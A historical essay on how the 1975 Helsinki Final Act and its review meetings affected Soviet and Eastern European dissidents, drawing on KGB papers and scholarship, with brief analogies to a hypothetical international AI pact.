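Alexeyeva credits Document No. 5 with generating publicity, but her account of it does not mention any child going home. An allied group, the Working Commission to Investigate the Use of Psychiatry for Political Purposes, got more tangible results. Founded in January 1977, it kept an index of dissidents held in mental hospitals. After it publicized the case of Mikhail Kopysov, a small-town hospital in the Voronezh region released him. Yuri Belov, who had already spent seven years in a hospital, was released after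 the commission had worked on his case for two more years.

The Final Act was only partly responsible for these releases. Dissidents had been collecting evidence of psychiatric abuse for twenty years, and in 1977 an international congress of psychiatrists in Honolulu condemned the Soviet Union for the abuse. Soviet psychiatrists then had to answer to foreign colleagues. In October 1978 their professional society set up an inquiry into cases presented by the commission's consultant, Aleksandr Voloshanovich, and a few patients went free. The authorities forced Voloshanovich to emigrate.

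The KGB understood the method well. On 15 November 1976, its chairman, Yuri Andropov, reported to the party's Central Committee that the group collected cases and passed them to the governments that had signed the Final Act, hoping to put pressure on Moscow over Basket III (the report is available in translation as the Wilson Center's *Committee for State Security Report*). According to Andropov, Orlov had asked an American diplomat to have Washington officially acknowledge the group and use its reports at Belgrade, rather than trying to "look for support among the people." Alexeyeva describes the same strategy, and their agreement is good evidence because she and Andropov had opposite reasons for writing.

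Activists elsewhere soon copied the method, announcing Helsinki groups in Ukraine and Lithuania before the end of 1976, in Georgia in January 1977 and in Armenia that April. Most of the groups' members came from national movements, which added to Moscow's alarm. Andropov reported that the leader of the Ukrainian group, the writer Mykola Rudenko, had told supporters he wanted Ukraine to secede.

### What the KGB counted

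Andropov surveyed Soviet dissent before Orlov's group existed. In the autumn of 1975 the leaders of the French and Italian Communist parties criticized Moscow's treatment of dissidents, and Soviet citizens heard about their criticism on foreign radio. On 29 December the KGB (1975) sent the Central Committee a reply to these complaints, with figures.

It counted 860 people serving sentences in labor camps and colonies for "especially grave" crimes against the state. That category included treason, so the figure is not quite the number of political prisoners, though historians often present it that way. Only 261 of the 860 were there for anti-Soviet agitation and propaganda. But the count also leaves out dissidents held in mental hospitals. Amnesty International put the number of imprisoned political and religious dissenters at 10,000 or more, according to JTA's *Amnesty International Report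 Confirms Charges That Jewish Prisoners Are Often Singled*. Different definitions explain some of this gap. Andropov also had a reason to prefer a small number, because he was arguing that repression affected "only certain individuals."

He relied mainly on warnings. KGB officers summoned people, told them that their conduct was impermissible, and let them go. The KGB called this "prophylactic" work and applied it to 63,108 people between 1971 and 1974. According to a table in the Bukovsky Archive's *Some Results of the Preventative-Prophylactic Work of the State Security Organs* (2018), 34,700 of them were warned for "politically harmful views" and 6,310 for suspicious ties with foreigners or for thinking of treason. In the same four years, the KGB recorded only 50 people who were criminally punished after an earlier warning. The warnings evidently worked mostly through fear, although some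 people may have become more careful rather than more obedient.

The National Security Archive (2006), a Washington research institute that published many of these papers, finds unusually few arrests of human-rights activists in 1975 and 1976. It attributes this to the KGB's concern for détente and for the Western Communist parties. That is probably right in part, but the KGB had been moving from prison sentences to warnings for years before the Final Act. Convictions for anti-Soviet agitation had already fallen from 1,601 in 1959–62 to 348 in 1971–74.

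In a report to the Central Committee, Andropov said that Moscow could make no concessions of principle to the French and Italian Communists, because each concession would lead to further demands. Anatoly Chernyaev, a Central Committee official who later advised Mikhail Gorbachev, saw the report as self-justification. In *Chernyaev diary (3 January 1976)* (2018), he took its message to be that the police would have to "continue to jail" dissidents whatever Moscow's partners in détente said.

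### The decision of January 1977

For eight months after the Moscow group's announcement, the KGB watched and threatened its members but did not arrest them. Around the new year, prosecutors searched the homes of eight people in Moscow and Ukraine, including Orlov and Alexeyeva. Andropov reported the results in a memorandum dated 5 January 1977 (Bukovsky Archive, *Stopping Helsinki Groups (5 Jan 1977\*, 22-A)*, 2018). He wrote that the groups "inflict serious political damage on the Soviet State" by casting doubt on its sincerity about the Final Act. He also claimed that the searches had found weapons, foreign currency and pornography.

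On 20 January he and the Soviet procurator-general, Roman Rudenko, asked the Central Committee to approve prosecutions. The Bukovsky Archive published their proposal as *How to halt Helsinki Groups (20 Jan 1977*, 123-A)* (2018). They wrote that warnings had stopped working because the leading dissidents were totally confident that nothing would happen to them and that the West would defend them. The dissidents also hoped to use the Belgrade meeting to make open criticism of the Soviet system legal.

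The plan treated each person differently:

- Police would arrest Aleksandr Ginzburg, who ran a fund for prisoners' families, at his home outside Moscow.
- They would also arrest Mykola Rudenko, but investigate him in Donetsk instead of Kiev, where he lived.
- Prosecutors would charge Orlov under a lesser article and leave him at liberty unless "he forces us" to arrest him.
- Tomas Venclova, a member of the Lithuanian group, would get the permit he wanted to visit the United States.

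Andropov and Roman Rudenko admitted that prosecutions might cause a scandal in the West and upset some Communist parties, but wrote that "we have no other choice" because the dissidents were setting a dangerous example. They expected a firm line to steady the situation in Czechoslovakia and Poland and show Western governments that pressure was useless. The Central Committee's secretariat adopted a resolution on the matter on 25 January. Police arrested Ginzburg, Mykola Rudenko and Orlov in February, and Shcharansky in March.

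The National Security Archive explains the decision in two ways. The regime saw the movement as a real danger, and détente was failing and bringing Moscow fewer benefits. The proposal supports the first explanation much more directly than the second. It contains no argument that détente was no longer worth protecting, and it suggests telling the West that stopping interference in Soviet affairs was "in keeping with the policy of detente."

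President Jimmy Carter's conduct in office cannot explain the plan, which was proposed on 20 January 1977, the day he took office, and the searches came even earlier. Many people in Moscow blamed the arrests on his lack of firmness, and some in the West blamed his open sympathy for dissidents. The Soviet government may have been reacting to what it expected of him, and his first weeks as president may help explain why Orlov, whom the plan left at liberty, was soon in custody.

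In 1978 a Moscow court convicted Orlov of anti-Soviet agitation, a more serious charge than the one in the plan, and sentenced him to seven years in a labor camp and five in internal exile. The Russian republic's Supreme Court annulled the verdict in 1990, in a ruling published by the National Security Archive (2016). The judges accepted the argument Orlov had made from the start, that he had criticized officials for not complying with "specific points of international agreements on human rights" and that this was not a crime.

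Most of the groups survived the first arrests. By Alexeyeva's count, the police arrested fifteen members of the five groups in 1977 and 1978, but only the Georgian group collapsed. The others found new members. The Moscow group produced 26 reports for the Belgrade meeting and 138 for the next, which opened in Madrid in 1980.

Support also spread beyond Moscow's liberal intellectuals, who had supplied most of the signatures on the protest letters of 1968. Muscovites made up 70 percent of the signers that year, but only 27 percent of those who wrote to protest the arrests of the Moscow group's members in 1977 and 1978. Most of the others were veterans of religious, national or human-rights movements, in places where signing was more dangerous. Alexeyeva thinks this coalition was the one result nobody had expected. The movements shared few goals, but each could find something it wanted in the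 humanitarian clauses.

### Charter 77 and the United Nations covenants

Charter 77, Czechoslovakia's best-known dissident manifesto, relied mainly on two international human rights covenants, though it is often described as a product of the Final Act. RFE/RL's *Text of Charter 77* (1997) opens by citing issue no. 120 of the Czechoslovak Collection of Laws, dated 13 October 1976, in which the government had published the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. From the day the covenants came into force, the authors wrote, "our citizens have the right, and our state the duty, to abide by them."

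Charter 77 went through the covenants article by article. It cited article 17 of the covenant on civil and political rights against telephone bugging, and article 12 against obstacles to leaving the country. It cited article 13 of the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights against the exclusion of young people from schools over their parents' opinions. Its first sentence mentions the Final Act, but only as the place where governments "confirmed" the covenants, and the Act appears later in a list of documents that also protect these rights. Charter 77's spokesmen also put the covenants first in their letter to the Federal Assembly, which the National Security Archive has translated. They reminded the Assembly that it had ratified the covenants in November 1975, and added that the Final Act had "solemnly confirmed" their relevance.

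People who were there have confused the Final Act with the covenants. The Slovak journalist Martin Šimečka recalls in Eurozine's *How the Helsinki Final Act changed my life* (2025) that the Collection of Laws printed the Helsinki accords, but it printed the covenants. The difference mattered because the covenants, unlike the Final Act, were treaties that the state had ratified and published among its own laws.

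Helsinki still had some effect. Czechoslovakia signed the covenants in 1968 but left them unratified for seven years, until the Assembly approved them three months after the summit. The timing suggests that the summit played a part, but it cannot prove this alone. H. Gordon Skilling's article *Socialism and Human Rights* records that on 8 November 1975, more than a year before Charter 77, three prominent Czech dissenters called on the government to carry out both the Helsinki agreement and the covenants. Charter 77's founders chose 1977 partly because of the Belgrade meeting. The U.S. Helsinki Commission's *Human Rights in Czechoslovakia* (2016) reports that when the governments met in Madrid, Charter 77 asked the Czechoslovak delegation to honor Principle VII.

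Dissidents under a government that signs a thin AI pact could still quote any human-rights treaty that their government had ratified and published. But they would have no scheduled meeting, like the one in Belgrade, at which other governments were due to ask whether theirs had kept such promises.

The signers prepared the charter in secret. About ten people collected the first 240 signatures on separate cards, and the drafts carried false dates to mislead the police. On 6 January 1977 the playwright Václav Havel and two companions were taking the charter to the Assembly when security officers surrounded their car and seized the papers. But a German journalist had already arranged publication abroad, and four leading Western European newspapers ran the story the next day.

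The Czechoslovak authorities responded harshly, and their top legal officials found the charter seditious. But the party's Presidium decided that nobody should face charges just for signing it, according to an April 1977 police report described by the National Security Archive (2007). Prosecutors had to find other grounds for charging signatories. The leaders may have wanted to avoid a trial over whether citizens could ask the state to obey its own published laws.

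The Czechoslovak authorities punished people who signed Charter 77. Police had interrogated 251 people by the beginning of April 1977. Employers dismissed signers, and the authorities forced some of them abroad. Officials also organized meetings at which, Šimečka writes, hundreds of thousands of people voted to condemn a text that most had never read. In October 1979 a court sentenced six signers to between two and five years in prison for subversion. State Department analysts called the movement's prospects "bleak" that year, partly because it had little support outside the intelligentsia. Ten years after the Charter was published, barely more than 1,000 people had signed it, and RFE/RL counts only about a quarter of them as active dissidents.

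Šimečka also remembers Czechoslovak Communists using the Final Act's language on non-intervention to dismiss foreign criticism of how they treated dissidents. He was twenty when the charter appeared, and the government had barred him from university. At the time he considered détente a betrayal, but he changed his mind in the 1980s, after Western journalists and professors began visiting his family at home.

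### After Afghanistan

Until the end of 1979, Moscow punished its critics selectively. It attacked Sakharov in the press but left him free, and it let more Jews emigrate in 1978 and 1979. The CIA's *Soviet Dissent and Its Repression Since The 1975 Helsinki Accords* (1985) suggests that Moscow mixed repression with leniency to keep progress possible on arms control and trade.

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ended most of that business. In January 1980 the authorities exiled Sakharov to the closed city of Gorky. That November, Patricia Blake's *Time* article *Killing the Spirit of Helsinki* reported that Jewish emigration had fallen from an average of 4,275 people a month in 1979 to 1,625. The KGB had arrested or exiled 44 members of the five Helsinki groups. Prosecutors charged some of them with rape or weapons possession, which made them look like common criminals.

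A British delegate at Madrid counted 300 arrests in the year since the campaign had intensified. Amnesty International had learned of more than 400 people newly imprisoned or restricted between 1975 and mid-1979, according to JTA's *Amnesty International Reports on Imprisoned Dissenters in the USSR*. The two counts use different rules, but the later pace was much higher. By 1982 the police had arrested almost everyone in the open groups. The National Security Archive dates the peak of arrests and harsh sentences to 1983.

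This sequence fits the view that Moscow had restrained the police because of what it hoped to gain from the West, but there are other possible causes. The 1980 strikes in Poland gave Soviet leaders a new reason to fear organized dissent, and 1983 was Andropov's only full year as general secretary. The best evidence that foreign opinion mattered comes from KGB papers. In 1975 Andropov assured the Central Committee that his officers considered the interests of foreign Communist parties before taking "especially acute actions," and in 1977 he weighed the likely scandal before deciding to accept it.

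If that is right, dissidents were protected in 1975 and 1976 mainly because Moscow hoped to keep trade, arms talks and goodwill. A thin pact could protect dissidents in the same way only if the dictatorship believed its partner would risk the pact over prisoners.

CIA analysts concluded that Soviet repression had grown since 1975 largely because the Final Act had inspired more dissent. The agreement gave the regime's critics new ways to challenge the government, and more of them went to prison for doing so. Judging the agreement by the number of arrests would therefore mistake some of its success in encouraging dissent for failure.

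Alexeyeva also judged that the groups had failed in their main aim of moderating repression with Western help. She wrote that the Soviet leaders had to choose between losing prestige abroad and losing control at home, and that they gave up the prestige. Yet she believed that the KGB would have persecuted far more people, perhaps much more harshly, if it had been able to ignore Western opinion.

In July 1985 the CIA reported that the Soviet police had "effectively repressed" open human-rights activity and nationalist dissent, and that religious groups, though hard hit, were now the most active. It expected Gorbachev, who had become general secretary that March, to offer minor concessions at most. The next year his government sent Orlov from internal exile to the United States as part of a deal that also settled a spy scandal.

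## 1977 to 1991: the review meetings, and how much credit Helsinki deserves

Yuri Orlov founded the Moscow Helsinki Group to supply the Belgrade meeting with evidence, but when the meeting opened on 4 October 1977 he was in a KGB prison awaiting trial. Belgrade was the first *review meeting*, a conference where the signatories examined each other's compliance with the Final Act. Two longer ones followed, in Madrid from 1980 to 1983 and in Vienna from 1986 to 1989.

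Delegates at these meetings discussed how each government had carried out the Act, put forward new proposals, and tried to agree on a concluding document. They worked by consensus, so any of the thirty-five governments could block the text. Moscow could therefore keep criticism out of the document, but it couldn't stop a delegate from naming a prisoner during the discussions. Western governments could likewise block provisions Moscow wanted.

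### Who supplied the evidence

Congress set up the US Helsinki Commission in 1976 to monitor human rights in the socialist countries. Representative Millicent Fenwick of New Jersey had proposed it after meeting dissidents in Moscow the previous summer. The State Department and the White House resented legislators intruding on foreign policy, according to Bloed's *Human Rights Activism and the End of the Cold War* (2023), a review of Sarah Snyder's book of the same name. The commission's members and staff still went to Belgrade with the American delegation.

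A commission official, Spencer Oliver, told Snyder (2016) that Arthur Goldberg, who led the American delegation at Belgrade, had the idea for a private American monitoring organization because he had worked with private groups at the United Nations. The Ford Foundation gave the new organization, Helsinki Watch, $400,000 for two years, meant to last until the end of the Madrid meeting. Helsinki Watch's first task was to write reports on abuses in the Soviet Union, Eastern Europe and the United States and release them when the Madrid meeting opened. In 1982 it helped found an international federation of similar monitoring groups.

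By then, evidence about a prisoner could pass from his wife to a dissident, then to an office in New York, and then to an American diplomat who could present it to the prisoner's own government. Bloed, who helped set up the Dutch committee and so is hardly neutral, calls the human-rights groups the "36th player" at the meetings and thinks Western governments depended on them for information that their own agencies lacked. The groups never got a seat, and the scholar Andrei Zagorski, whose work Pap (2025) summarizes in *Deal-makers, Human Rights Activists, and the Everyday Politics of the Helsinki Process*, points out that they could influence the talks only through governments.

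### Belgrade and Madrid

The Belgrade meeting produced almost no formal agreement, and its concluding document was short and vague. In a chapter of Hechenblaikner and Brait's *Freedom and Security*, the historian Hermann Wentker writes that the Warsaw Pact governments had agreed beforehand to make no more concessions. The Americans pressed hard on human rights, and the Soviet delegation resisted just as hard. The head of the West German delegation, Per Fischer, said there had been no real negotiations.

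Western diplomats had previously raised individual cases in confidence, but according to Zagorski, the Carter administration's delegates now began to identify people by name in public. The Soviet delegation did not walk out, and it agreed to a second meeting. But publicity did not protect Orlov, whom a Moscow court sentenced two months after the meeting ended.

At the Madrid meeting, Moscow wanted agreement to hold a European disarmament conference. It hoped the conference would repair its reputation as a peaceful power, which the invasion of Afghanistan had damaged, and encourage the Western peace movement to oppose new NATO missiles. In exchange, it offered concessions on family reunification, marriages between citizens of different states, and the working conditions of foreign journalists. The concessions surprised its allies. East Germany's leader, Erich Honecker, knew that easier family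 reunification would encourage more of his citizens to apply to leave.

The talks stalled in 1981 when Washington asked for more, and Poland's declaration of martial law that December nearly ended them. The Reagan administration wanted to punish Moscow and make any agreement conditional on better treatment of people in the Eastern bloc. West German foreign minister Hans-Dietrich Genscher persuaded it not to abandon the meeting. In September 1983 the governments agreed on a substantial document, and Moscow got its disarmament conference.

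Governments agreed in the Madrid document to decide family reunification and marriage applications within six months in normal practice, and not to take away people's jobs or housing for applying. They also affirmed workers' right to form trade unions. Poland's government accepted that provision a year after banning Solidarity, the independent union that millions of Poles had joined.

Soviet treatment of dissidents worsened even as the text agreed at the review meetings improved. The Moscow group dissolved itself in September 1982, when only three of its members were still free. Wentker calls the Soviet concessions tactical, and the record supports him. The Soviet government agreed to administrative rules in exchange for a disarmament conference and had no intention of tolerating an organized opposition.

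But the police failed to destroy the network abroad. The historian Douglas Selvage concludes from the papers of Warsaw Pact security services that Communist governments still needed Western economic help and arms-control agreements, which limited how far repression could go. Pap reports that Selvage calls this "transformation by linkage."

A smaller meeting in Ottawa in 1985, which dealt only with human rights, indirectly supports him. Soviet delegates refused to respond when others raised imprisoned Helsinki monitors, Sakharov's exile or emigration, and the meeting ended without a document. Because human rights were the only subject, Moscow had nothing to gain by giving way. A thin pact would have the reverse problem, because its meetings would cover only the danger and governments would have no chance to trade a prisoner's release for something else.

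### Vienna

The Vienna meeting opened in November 1986, a year and a half after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. That December Anatoly Marchenko, a founding member of the Moscow group, died in prison after a long hunger strike for the release of political prisoners. He had addressed his appeal to the delegates in Vienna. The following week Gorbachev telephoned Sakharov in Gorky and told him he could return to Moscow. In February 1987 the government announced it had pardoned about 140 people convicted of political offenses.

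Soviet diplomats surprised everyone at Vienna by proposing a human-rights conference in Moscow. Western delegations were unsure how to respond, and the activists disagreed about whether it was a trick or a sign of real change. To win support, Soviet officials invited Helsinki Watch and the US Helsinki Commission to visit. Snyder attributes the proposal partly to the influence of these organizations. Bloed thinks she gives them slightly too much credit, because Moscow was also using them to persuade Western governments.

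The proposal to hold a conference in Moscow gave the West leverage. In *Perhaps Without You, Our Revolution Would Not Be* (2011), Snyder writes that Gorbachev took steps to make the conference acceptable. She says his concessions included releasing political prisoners, granting exit visas to people whom officials had refused for years, and allowing travel to the West. This is the clearest link between a review meeting and people's release.

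The Vienna meeting also changes the argument about standing. In 1975 Moscow got its summit before it had to act on human rights. At Vienna, Gorbachev wanted the prestige of hosting a human-rights conference, and he had to release people before Western governments would agree to come. Western governments could bargain with the prestige that critics had wanted to deny Moscow, but only until they granted it.

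The historian Oliver Bange argues that Gorbachev's government traded human-rights concessions for progress on military matters. Pap reports that the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, saw this as a "sell-out" of the security of socialist societies. The Stasi had no reason to praise the Helsinki process, so its alarm suggests that the concessions were more than cosmetic.

The concluding document of January 1989 affirmed the right to leave one's country and return to it. It also recognized citizens' right to monitor compliance with the Act, alone or with others, which Orlov had been sent to a labor camp for doing. Under a new procedure, a government could demand information about a case, and the accused government had to reply. If the reply was unsatisfactory, the complaining government could ask for a meeting and then bring the case to all the other signatories. Only governments, not prisoners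 themselves, could start the procedure.

*Diplomacy and Its Influences* calls Vienna an unprecedented breakthrough on human rights and gives much of the credit to the delegates' negotiating skill. That skill no doubt helped with the text, but the change of government in Moscow seems more likely to have made the difference, since capable diplomats had also gone to Belgrade and Ottawa and come back with very little.

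### How the Act's critics came to use it

Western criticism of the Act faded once campaigners and politicians found they could use it. Reagan had denounced the Helsinki trip in 1975, but as president he let his delegation at Madrid negotiate for nearly three years to add to the Act. The delegation's leader, Max Kampelman, belonged to the Committee on the Present Danger, a group formed largely out of alarm about détente. American immigration reformers cited the Act's family reunification provisions against US law, and the NAACP used American commitments under the Act to demand attention to racial discrimination at home.

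Henry Kissinger changed his view the most. During the negotiations he called part of the document "Basket III crap," according to the historian Kai Hebel in Engelsberg Ideas' *The Helsinki Final Act*, but Kissinger later took back his criticisms. In the Atlantic Council's *Fifty years later, the Helsinki process stands as a turning point*, the former ambassador Daniel Fried quotes Kissinger's later remark on the conference that "turning points often pass unrecognized by contemporaries."

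These are the views of officials and campaigners, and public opinion may have changed less, or not at all. Not every critic changed his mind, either. Sempa's *The Final Act*, a hostile review of Michael Cotey Morgan's history of the agreement, sides with the conservative writer James Burnham, who thought the Act had legitimized Soviet control of Eastern Europe.

### The dispute over causes

The political scientist Daniel Thomas makes the largest claim for the Act. In *The Helsinki Effect* (Thomas, 2001), he argues that the norms established at Helsinki "contributed directly" to the end of communism in the Soviet bloc. According to a 1999 chapter, *The Helsinki accords and political change in Eastern Europe*, the Act made human rights a legitimate subject in relations between governments, which encouraged people in the East to form independent groups and gave sympathetic Westerners a justification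 for helping them. These groups could then challenge governments that had long controlled all organized public life. The chapter concedes that the effect was stronger in some countries than in others and that 1989 should not be reduced to one cause.

Snyder gives more weight to the people who used the norms. *Human Rights Activism and the End of the Cold War* argues that activists across borders made human rights central to East-West diplomacy. She too limits her claim, describing the Helsinki process as one of the factors that shaped Gorbachev's thinking. The title of her last chapter comes from a speech that Václav Havel gave to Helsinki Watch in February 1990, when he was president of Czechoslovakia. Havel was thanking his supporters, so he was not a disinterested source on what caused the revolution, although he had been in prison and knew the value of outside attention.

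Morgan's *The Final Act* (2018) focuses on why Moscow accepted the agreement. According to the reviewers in Fujii's *Acordo de Helsinque e o fim da Guerra Fria* (2020), Morgan argues that Brezhnev badly wanted legitimacy at home and abroad and thought a great European agreement would provide it. Brezhnev's government wrote the Act's principles into the Soviet constitution of 1977 and kept using the Act to bolster its legitimacy while foreigners quoted it against him. Morgan agrees with the critics of 1975 about what Moscow wanted but disagrees about the Act's effect, arguing that it "established the rules for revising" the status quo. He also says that it did not cause the end of the Cold War.

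In his introduction to the reviews of Morgan's book, Vladislav Zubok, a historian who grew up in the Soviet Union, doubts that the Act helped cause the country's collapse. In his view, Brezhnev's strategy did not fail. Détente let Moscow build a large and profitable network of oil and gas pipelines to the West, the kind of outside help that Sakharov had feared. Zubok calls Gorbachev's leadership "the strangest accident in Soviet history" and thinks the Soviet Union fell because Gorbachev's reforms went wrong.

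He also recounts that Yuri Andropov, the KGB chief, supported the Act and was among the few Soviet leaders who hoped that a new foreign policy would prepare the way for reform at home. But Andropov thought that Soviet society would need at least another decade to be ready for the openness the Act promised, and Gorbachev came to power ten years after Helsinki.

Other skeptics credit other causes. Sempa cites Reagan's military buildup, American aid to Afghan rebels and pressure on the Soviet economy through oil prices. Jonathan Hunt, who admires Morgan's book, points to debt, since Eastern European governments borrowed heavily from Western banks in the 1970s and then suffered when American interest rates rose. Gottfried Niedhart, a German historian of détente, finds insufficient proof that the Act decisively undermined Communist governments, or that it influenced Gorbachev when he accepted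 a united Germany inside NATO in 1990.

Much of this disagreement comes down to Gorbachev. If he freed dissidents because Helsinki had changed what he and his advisers believed, the Act deserves some of the credit he gets. It deserves much less if he would have freed them anyway. Morgan's best evidence is that Gorbachev told conservative colleagues that real détente with the West required releasing dissidents and opening up Soviet society. This shows that he was willing to release prisoners for good relations with the West, but not that he had come to accept Principle VII. Snyder herself writes, in a passage Bloed quotes, that the new leaders had concluded the country could not develop without a change in human-rights policy.

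Saying that the Act "contributed" is also a modest claim, which almost everyone could accept, because the skeptics mostly deny that it was decisive. Its influence on how communism ended is easier to defend than its influence on whether communism would end. A bankrupt system might have collapsed without the Act, but the collapse could have been far more violent.

### Albania, Romania and Poland

Albania was the only European state to stay out of the Helsinki process altogether. Drawing on newly declassified Albanian archives, Mëhill Kaba finds that its leaders refused partly on ideological grounds and partly because they recognized that they needed isolation to keep the country stable. Chinese pressure was not the main reason. Albania's government, one of the most repressive in Europe, had judged that taking part was a threat to it.

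That government fell despite its isolation. Students demonstrated in Tirana in December 1990, the ruling party gave up its monopoly on power, and the opposition won the election of March 1992. A Communist regime could therefore fall without having signed the Act. But Albania's fell last, after its people had seen the others fall. If the Act helped bring down the Communist governments of Czechoslovakia or Poland, it may have helped in Albania too, so we cannot use Albania to judge what would have happened in a Europe without Helsinki.

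Romania signed in 1975 and remained brutally repressive for the next fourteen years. In 1977 the novelist Paul Goma publicly supported Charter 77, and about two hundred people signed his open letter to the Belgrade meeting. The police arrested him that April, and he went into exile in November. In 1989 Romania's delegation announced that it would not consider itself bound by the parts of the Vienna document it disliked. That December crowds and soldiers overthrew Nicolae Ceaușescu in fighting that killed more than a thousand people.

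So signing did not make a government less repressive, and Romania may also help to explain why. Western governments valued Ceaușescu's independence from Moscow and for years were reluctant to press him. He spent the 1980s paying off Romania's foreign debt, causing terrible hardship for the population, and by the spring of 1989 the country owed Western banks nothing. If Selvage is right that dependence on the West held the other governments back, repaying the debt removed that restraint on Ceaușescu. But Romania is only one example, and its secret police and Ceaușescu's personality are also plausible explanations.

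Poland had the strongest opposition in the bloc, and Helsinki does not deserve most of the credit for it. The Catholic Church had kept its own organization throughout Communist rule, and from 1978 the pope was Polish. Workers had struck over food prices in 1970 and 1976. In August 1980 the Gdańsk shipyard workers based their first demand, for free trade unions, on an International Labour Organization convention, just as Charter 77 had relied on the United Nations covenants. Fried, later ambassador in Warsaw, thinks the Communist system in Poland never really recovered from Solidarity. The Act gave the Polish opposition contacts and another text to cite, but the movement would probably have existed without it.

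Six signatories, all Communist governments in Eastern Europe, lost their monopoly on power between the summer of 1989 and the following January. Gorbachev had already made clear that Soviet troops would not rescue them, and people in each country were watching the others. The six collapses were therefore closer to one event than to six, and should not be counted as separate successes for Helsinki.

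Zubok makes a harder comparison with China, whose leaders never accepted the principles in the Final Act and resist them even more today. The Chinese Communist Party survived 1989 by sending troops against its own protesters. Its survival fits the theory that Helsinki norms mattered, but it fits equally well the theory that the deciding factor was willingness to shoot. Zubok adds that Brezhnev and the Soviet elite thought of themselves as Europeans and wanted to belong to a European order. Outsiders have less influence over a government that does not want to belong.

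### When the Act had force

The Soviet record is more informative than the comparisons between countries. The text of Principle VII stayed the same while the treatment of dissidents went from surveillance to mass arrests and then, by 1987, to releases, so the text alone cannot explain these changes.

Moscow's wants from the West did change, and so did the human rights concessions the West sought in return. At the Madrid meeting, Soviet leaders could get their disarmament conference by agreeing to rules about visas and marriages. Under Gorbachev they wanted arms agreements, economic help and a conference in Moscow, and by then Western governments were asking for the release of political prisoners.

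The Act mattered most when the Soviet leader was willing to respond to outside demands. Before Gorbachev, Western governments got only better texts and favors for individuals. Gorbachev was willing to reform, but he could have done so at his own pace and chosen which prisoners the world heard about if there had been no review meetings, no files compiled over ten years, and no dissidents to supply the prisoners' names.

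### After the Soviet Union

The human-rights conference that Gorbachev wanted met in Moscow in September 1991, while the Soviet Union was breaking up. The Helsinki meetings later became a permanent body, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). It monitors elections and had 13 missions in Europe and Central Asia on the Act's fiftieth anniversary in 2025.

Hebel marked that anniversary by calling the Act "a masterpiece of modern diplomacy" and a model for negotiating with enemies. He gives most of the credit to patient Western European negotiators and acknowledges that Russia's invasion of Ukraine has severely damaged the OSCE. Pap, writing the same year, suggests that the Act only postponed the conflicts between its principles, and that the Yugoslav wars and the present crisis in European security have exposed them again. Moscow and the West had both quoted the non-interference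 clause for fifteen years without agreeing on what it meant.

The Moscow Helsinki Group was re-established in 1989, and Ludmilla Alexeyeva returned from exile and led it for more than twenty years, until her death in 2018. Its co-chair, Dmitri Makarov, appeared on *Agents of the Future* (2021), a U.S. Helsinki Commission podcast for the group's forty-fifth anniversary. In January 2023 a Moscow court ordered the group to dissolve, after the Justice Ministry complained that it had held events in other regions while registered to work only in Moscow. Russia was still in the OSCE, but it was eleven months into a full-scale war in Ukraine and under heavy Western sanctions, so it had little left to lose in the West by closing a human-rights group.

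## 1972 to 2025: security agreements without human-rights terms

Principle VII was unusual. Democracies have made many security agreements with dictatorships, and most have no terms on how the dictatorship treats its own people. An AI survival pact wouldn't either. Nixon reached one of these agreements with China three months before he signed SALT I in Moscow.

### Shanghai, 1972

Nixon's week in China ended in February 1972 with the *Joint Communique between the United States and China* (1972), better known as the Shanghai Communiqué. Much of it sets out the two governments' differing positions. The United States declared its support for individual freedom for all the peoples of the world, while China declared that the people want revolution. Neither government promised the other anything about freedom or revolution. They agreed that states should respect each other's sovereignty and stay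 out of each other's internal affairs, whatever their social systems. They also pledged to work toward normal relations and to expand trade and "people-to-people contacts," as PBS's *Shanghai Communiqué Issued* summarizes it.

China gained a good deal from improved relations with the United States. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on the border in 1969, and Soviet leaders now had to consider how the United States would respond to another clash. Japan recognized the government in Beijing in September 1972. Trade between China and the United States grew from less than $100 million in 1972 to more than $7 billion in 1985.

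The trade figures come from *People's Republic of China* (Cohen 1988), which examines why the West exempted China from the human-rights policies it applied elsewhere. Roberta Cohen, who had been a deputy assistant secretary of state for human rights under Carter, reports that Nixon made clear before his trip that China's internal practices would not stand in the way. China was then in the middle of the Cultural Revolution, Mao Zedong's campaign of mass persecution. When Premier Zhou Enlai began telling Kissinger how the Red Guards, Mao's young militants, had confined him to his office, Kissinger replied that this was China's internal affair.

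But the agreement can't explain all the silence. Western governments and human-rights groups had also said little about the Cultural Revolution before 1972, when Washington had no relationship with Beijing to protect. Cohen gives other reasons for the silence: foreigners could not enter most of the country, Amnesty International had no hard information about Chinese prisoners until the late 1970s, and those prisoners had no lobby abroad like the one that campaigned for Soviet Jews.

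### Democracy Wall

A better test came in the winter of 1978–79, when the two governments established full diplomatic relations and Beijing had visible dissidents for the first time in decades. From November 1978, people put up posters on a wall in the Xidan district to complain about officials and argue about politics. Most wanted to reform socialism rather than abolish it, according to *Democracy Wall* (Chubb 2022). In December, one poster carried an appeal to President Carter to pay attention to human rights in China.

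Wei Jingsheng, an electrician at the Beijing Zoo, wrote that the government's four modernizations, of agriculture, industry, science and defense, would fail without democracy as a fifth. In March 1979 he accused Deng Xiaoping, China's leader, of becoming a new dictator. Police arrested him on 29 March, and that October a court sentenced him to fifteen years in prison for counterrevolutionary activity and passing military secrets to foreigners.

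Two months before Wei's arrest, Deng had visited Washington and told Carter that China was now permitting substantial freedom of speech. By Carter's account, which Cohen cites, he did not question this. After Wei was sentenced, the State Department said it was "surprised and disappointed by the severity" of the prison term, in its first public criticism of China on human rights. In these words, it objected to the length of the sentence more than to the conviction. The British government was more cautious. A minister told Parliament that it would consider "at the appropriate time" what to raise at the United Nations, and reminded the member who had asked that one of the charges concerned military secrets (Hansard, 1979).

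Time's *Peking cracks down on its domestic critics* reported that police went to the wall in November and seized about 500 copies of the transcript of Wei's trial. Liu Qing, the editor who had made the transcript available, received three years. The Carter administration made no further public protests about Chinese prisoners and raised no other cases in private. Patricia Derian, the assistant secretary of state for human rights, had at first agreed that the United States should build a relationship before it could hope for influence. She later compared the courtship of Beijing to "Home on the Range," in which a discouraging word is seldom heard.

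The sharpest argument inside the State Department was over selling police equipment to China. In 1980 the officials responsible for East Asia and for trade supported the sale and said that refusing would damage relations. Deputy Secretary Warren Christopher refused, partly because the new American embassy in Beijing had sent a frank report on labor camps and political trials. A few months into 1981, while Chinese police were rounding up what remained of the democracy movement, the Reagan administration reversed his decision and approved fingerprinting equipment, computers and other items, though not shotguns.

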